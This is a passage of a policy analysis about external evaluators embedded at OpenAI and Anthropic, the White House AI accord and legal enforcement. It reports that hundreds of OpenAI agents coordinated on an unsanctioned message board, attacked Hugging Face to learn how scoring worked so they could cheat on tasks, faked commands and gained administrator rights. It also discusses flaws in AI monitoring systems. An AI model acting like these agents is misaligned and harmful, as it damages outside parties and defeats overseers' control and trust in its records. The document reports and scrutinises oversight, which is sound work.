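AEF-1 and OpenAI's playbook can make a pre-release test more credible, but such a test comes late and shows little of what happens inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Serious failures may also occur while a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

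OpenAI began letting evaluators work on its premises in the summer of 2026. By November, it had signed agreements with four organisations.

### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

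The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had been careful enough.

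OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method would tend to miss agents that had used the unsanctioned message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300. To check that set, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

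The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

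The investigators could not establish some things. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have caught them.

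The records may also have been incomplete or altered. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked to test whether they could. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden tampering. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the general terms of the work and state whether important information was missing. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than 100, some of which METR paraphrased for the public.

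Companies can influence a report in ways that a redaction statement does not show. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The worry is understandable when every investigation needs the company's invitation, but it also gives readers a reason to expect a gentler report than one from an investigator with a legal right of entry.

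### The monitoring pilot

A separate exercise ran from 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

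The two researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. Their findings are therefore good evidence that outsiders could spot problems the company had missed, but weak evidence of how well the monitoring works now.

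OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Keeping details of a security weakness private is sensible, particularly before anyone has confirmed the fix, but it is harder to justify stopping evaluators from telling readers that information has been removed. METR and Redwood had been able to tell readers this in some earlier evaluations and said they expected more transparency in future ones.

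### Altman's pledge and the dismissals

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's response to the attack.

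OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and he described that communication as his job. In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he added that OpenAI had put nothing in writing and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

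Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the researchers did anything wrong, and less about whether contact with evaluators played a part. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's first report, in which unnamed people said OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this. Without the details of the alleged breach, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or using it as a pretext.

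Either way, the dismissals could lead other employees to say less to evaluators when they are unsure what they may share. The three researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to the evaluators. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four organisations it chose in November.

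### The November agreements

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising the four organisations access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ considerably between organisations.

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the systems that control them.

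METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR has more freedom there than Apollo because it can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. METR and OpenAI also plan a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that they were still discussing its scope.

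Transluce will assess whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough and broad enough. It hopes to follow this in early 2027 with a study of how the results affect release decisions. The second study would come closer to examining the company's conduct, but for now it is only a shared intention.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will help to monitor training runs and debug models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This could make the models safer, but an organisation that helps to fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the fix worked. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes much of OpenAI's announcement, compares the arrangement to contract work. It also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

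The table draws on these accounts, along with UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and reporting by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question studied | Do models try to subvert alignment or control, and would OpenAI detect it? | What misaligned behaviour arose in the largest reinforcement learning run? | Are the alignment tests after training good and broad enough? | What do models' internals show about problems in training? |
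| Duration | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks; about eight more intended in 2027 | Not stated |
| Access | Code, data, training records and saved model versions, for agreed claims, models and periods | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Internal models and training runs |
| Choice of staff to speak to | OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest people | Not stated | OpenAI approves | Not stated |
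| OpenAI's redaction right | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but no results on models used only internally | Lessons as the work proceeds |

### What Apollo may see and say

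Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. One public report will cover the training claim and another will cover the other three. Clear claims let an evaluator look for evidence against them. But OpenAI and Apollo agreed on which models and periods the assessment covers, so a claim could hold up in the assessment and still be false for a model it did not cover.

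OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo might have trouble enforcing that promise, because it would first have to learn that the information existed and then show that OpenAI's stated reason was not the real one.

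OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines to do so, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

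Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if the logs Apollo had access to showed the gap. If OpenAI declined and Apollo had no such logs, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and that Apollo was therefore less sure whether models had attempted subversion, but not what the engineer had said. Readers would know that something was unresolved, but might not be able to tell whether it was a minor disagreement or a serious failure.

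There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because employees can be mistaken and a published error about a company's security would be hard to correct. The right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing. The weakness is that OpenAI can refuse without showing that the employee was wrong.

Redactions work similarly. OpenAI may remove evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how this affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring pilot, but readers who cannot see the evidence cannot check the work themselves and have to trust Apollo's judgment.

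### How far the access falls short

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with "employee-like access". An employee can ask a colleague an unplanned question or come across a concern in a discussion about something else. Von Arx argued that such contact helps evaluators find their blind spots.

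After the announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only with employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but the published terms support him on access. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access, and that nobody could tell him why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

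OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in its October proposal that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. thezvi writes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

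The agreements come closer to meeting some of the conditions in the evaluators' September open letter. OpenAI chose several organisations with different expertise, as the letter asked, and Apollo can publish its methods and the conditions of its work. The agreements fall furthest short on the condition that evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments. Apollo also lacks full editorial control over its reports, because OpenAI can keep supporting evidence out of them. The letter's ban on retaliation protects evaluators, but the October dispute was about employees who had dealt with them.

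Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams. A company needs some way to keep out people who pose a security risk. But an unlimited veto would also let it exclude critics, and an evaluator that knows this may avoid proposing them.

### Trade secrets and other reasons for caution

Reuters reported in October that companies fear evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. The concern is realistic because few organisations do this work and they move between competitors. METR investigated Anthropic's incidents after OpenAI's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Even honest evaluators who have seen how one company trains its models cannot forget what they saw when advising on another company's models.

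The concern justifies some of OpenAI's restrictions better than others. Keeping devices on the premises and removing technical details from reports directly protect secrets. It is less clear that restricting which employees Apollo may talk to does, since Apollo already has access to relevant code and training data, and discussing the same training run with one more engineer would add little risk. Full access to Slack is a harder case because it would expose unrelated products, personnel matters and legal advice, but OpenAI could instead open only the channels that concern the models under study.

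OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A cautious start is defensible for a company giving outsiders this much access for the first time. The case for caution would be more convincing if OpenAI had set a date or a test for widening access, and if its chief executive, Sam Altman, had not already promised more. When OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

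Apollo Research had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access, resources and influence on decisions. It still accepted OpenAI's terms, calling the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. By 4 December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Transluce also said that its own access had not been like an employee's. Apollo can make such complaints in public because it has the right to describe its working conditions, but it cannot expand the scope without OpenAI's agreement.

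## Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged employee-like access before Altman did. In an essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

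Privately, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms, a large exception to the promise Amodei had made less than a month earlier.

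### METR's access and the criteria for evaluators

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

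Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. OpenAI selects which of its employees Apollo may speak to.

METR's terms come close to the open letter's condition that evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work. The main gap is in access to details of model architecture. Anthropic worries that these could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. A change in architecture can affect safety, though. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less. METR would want to know about such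 a change before Anthropic had decided whether the stakes justified sharing it.

Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it may dispute. The third adds employee-like access. SecureBio is at the first level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for an unfamiliar partner, but it means an evaluator has to write reports that Anthropic approves before it can publish without approval.

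Anthropic set four criteria for evaluators. They need deep expertise, including knowing how a test can mislead when a model only pretends to be aligned. They should be independent, owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. They should have access to training and safeguards, and they should be free to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can act on a bad finding, whereas METR has no such regulator to report to.

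### The Accenture appointment

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, will be in charge of the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, according to its *Updates*.

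Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly, and it already did a lot of other business with Accenture. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

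Direct funding does not necessarily breach the evaluators' open letter, which was published on the day of the appointment. The letter's ban on other significant business is a bigger problem, because Accenture and Anthropic have a joint business group, which is hard to call insignificant. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so its sales could fall if Faculty reported a serious fault in the model.

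A large commercial evaluator has some advantages. Accenture could probably survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fee more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing access to models, and clients who had relied on a false assurance would blame Accenture. Anthropic also presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. These are reasons to use Accenture alongside other evaluators, but Accenture still has an interest in Claude's reputation.

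Anthropic said that evaluation should be funded from pooled or government sources in the long term, but that the work was too urgent to wait for them. Until those sources exist, it plans to work with several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR would use its own funds, and the deal with Accenture is not exclusive. This is a fair reply to the objection about payment, but a pooled fund would leave the joint business group in place.

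The appointment also fits poorly with Anthropic's criterion of independence, which it published four weeks later. Faculty's partnership was still at an early stage then, and Anthropic said its other evaluators had more limited access and publication rights than METR. Faculty, the evaluator with the closest known commercial ties, therefore appears to have less freedom to publish than METR.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies or their executives does not cover personal ties.

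### The investigation of the four incidents

Under a separate agreement, METR is investigating the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic described the access as wide-ranging. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

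On paper, this is a considerable improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. That question may matter even more at Anthropic, which searched its own training for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and could not identify a single root cause. The company found examples of such reasoning in training runs, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggested that the training was not directly rewarding it. An independent team might interpret the same records differently, if it has access to them.

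Tom's Guide reported that METR was already at work in early October, so the first eight weeks should have ended by early December. As of 6 December, there was no public sign of a result. METR's list of updates showed none in late November, but that list is incomplete, since it omits METR's largest published study of Anthropic.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

That study of the pace of Anthropic's research began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic regards it as separate from the embedded evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, addresses whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before, how much of any increase is due to AI, and whether some bottleneck will prevent further acceleration. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time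 to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic and METR had set a broad scope for the interviews beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR acknowledges in its report, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic also withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive.

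METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it would rise by 19 points a year at 1.9 times that pace. The estimate varies with the method, as the figures in METR's report and in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show.

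| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated. The best models get fewer and fewer questions wrong, so further progress is harder to measure.

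Attributing the increase to AI is harder. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, an 80% share means that Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

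Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they are right, much of the extra work does not lead to better models, perhaps because experiments still take time and computing power. But they may be overestimating, and METR warns that such reports are hard to interpret.

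People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but it saw signs that this could change soon. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. METR is not confident in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

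### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's finding on bottlenecks is therefore among its least certain, and readers can see little of the evidence for it.

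Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

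This is a better argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrecy, since a public report on the dangers of acceleration should not cause more of it. But there are both safety and commercial reasons to remove the same material, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove, so a reader cannot tell which redactions were necessary for safety. The October terms for METR's embedded team limit redactions to narrow categories, but Anthropic had much broader rights over this assessment, so it does not show whether the newer terms work.

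### The August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had already described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic reported less confidence in that assessment than before because the most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

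METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its central estimate leaned high, but a reader would have assumed the figure was further below 2.

Anthropic's internal safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold by then.

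### What the reviews changed

On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's work prompted the announcement, but there are other explanations. McCandlish had said on 5 November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. The private risk report shows that the company had been close to the threshold since August. Anthropic also had to consider what it must tell investors before selling shares.

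Anthropic's stated reason also differed from METR's. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, whereas METR's main evidence was progress that had already happened. METR may still have influenced the decision, since Anthropic had the draft while preparing the redactions. Internal records of what Anthropic had planned to announce before it read the draft would help settle this, but none are public.

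Other effects are easier to trace. Preparing for METR's incident investigation led Anthropic to discover a fourth break-in before the investigators had reported anything. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) also published an updated version of its review of the February risk report to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

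Without METR's review of the August report, outsiders would not have learned that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two. But METR could not make Anthropic slow down, and Anthropic had said in September that it would keep training and releasing frontier models while it worked with evaluators.

### Is access evidence?

Shortly after the September pledges, the Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article on how to make such access produce useful results. It argues that access does not itself amount to evidence. An evaluator with a desk and a login still has to find relevant records and interpret them correctly. Readers then need to see enough of the evidence to judge whether the conclusion follows.

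METR's access met the first of these requirements well. The scores of unreleased models undermine the argument that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump with the Mythos models. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the public models could have made that argument. No outsider could have obtained those scores, or the private risk report, without Anthropic's help.

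Interpreting the evidence was harder. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. More data would not necessarily have solved this. The employees who reported a twelvefold gain in productivity had full access to their own work, but their estimates are still weak evidence of how fast the models are improving.

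The Brookings title is most convincing on checking. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, so its independence matters more than if the evidence were public. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. In METR's favour, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

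Access can also shrink during an assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for safety work to catch up, and the result would have helped show whether the company's spending matched his words.

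## The White House accord and the laws that could give it force

Anthropic could drop a question from METR's study because nobody could require the company to answer it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each promised to let an outside auditor or evaluator assess its safeguards. The accord is voluntary, so whether anyone can enforce it depends on other laws. By December, authorities in Washington, California and Brussels were questioning, investigating or suing some of the signatories under those laws.

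### What the companies signed

The accord is one page of text and one page of signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as President Donald Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISSI in May, is not among them.

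The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to hacking and biological and chemical threats, and would keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outsider would each check that these controls worked. An independent board committee would receive reports from both and make sure the company fixed any problems.

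Under the accord, a company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems are functioning as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This is narrower than a promise of outside testing because it covers the company's safeguards, not the model. A company could keep it without letting SecureBio test whether a new model can help someone make a virus. But because the controls apply during training, the promise also covers a stage of development that pre-release tests miss.

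The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories committed to the steps whether or not they are codified.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define "independent". METR would presumably qualify, but so might Accenture, despite its joint business group with Anthropic. The accord sets no schedule, so a company could arrange one assessment and never repeat it. The evaluator's report goes to the board committee, and neither the public nor the government has a right to see it. Business Standard points out that the accord also sets no testing method and does not establish a common government-appointed auditor.

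Trump signed the accord alongside the companies, but it gives his administration no remedy if they breach it. He told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators show that these gaps already matter. The company linked the agreements to the accord, but each evaluator is studying a limited question and none is assessing the company's controls as a whole. OpenAI may commission more work or consider its promise kept. Nobody outside the company has the authority to decide whether the four studies amount to the assessment it agreed to.

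The federal government's reviews of new models do not fill the gaps. In June, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that participation was voluntary. The administration met the leading companies in August to settle how this would work, then kept the resulting framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The accord, by contrast, is public, which makes its promises easier to use against the companies that made them.

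### When a broken promise is deception

US consumer protection law can punish an AI company for misleading people about having an outside assessment, but it does not require the company to promise one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that could affect their choices.

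In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began the investigation in the summer and sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The FTC uses subpoenas to gather evidence, and issuing one does not amount to an accusation.

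The FTC would have a plausible case against a signatory that told business customers an independent evaluator had confirmed that its monitoring works, when the evaluator had examined one training run and had to leave out its main criticism. Customers could well rely on that statement when choosing a model. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that signed the accord and then did nothing, because the company could say it still intended to find an evaluator and the accord sets no deadline. OpenAI's August promise to review its approach to third-party testing would be just as hard for the FTC to enforce.

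Deception law therefore works best against precise claims about the present, which gives companies a reason to avoid making them. A company that promises only to "take safety seriously" gives regulators almost nothing to check, unlike a competitor that publishes detailed containment rules. A statute that requires disclosure avoids this problem because a company that stays silent also breaks the law.

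### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and related incidents. He brought two claims, both under general laws that predate modern AI.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It resembles an FTC deception case. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only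 when Hugging Face told it, days later.

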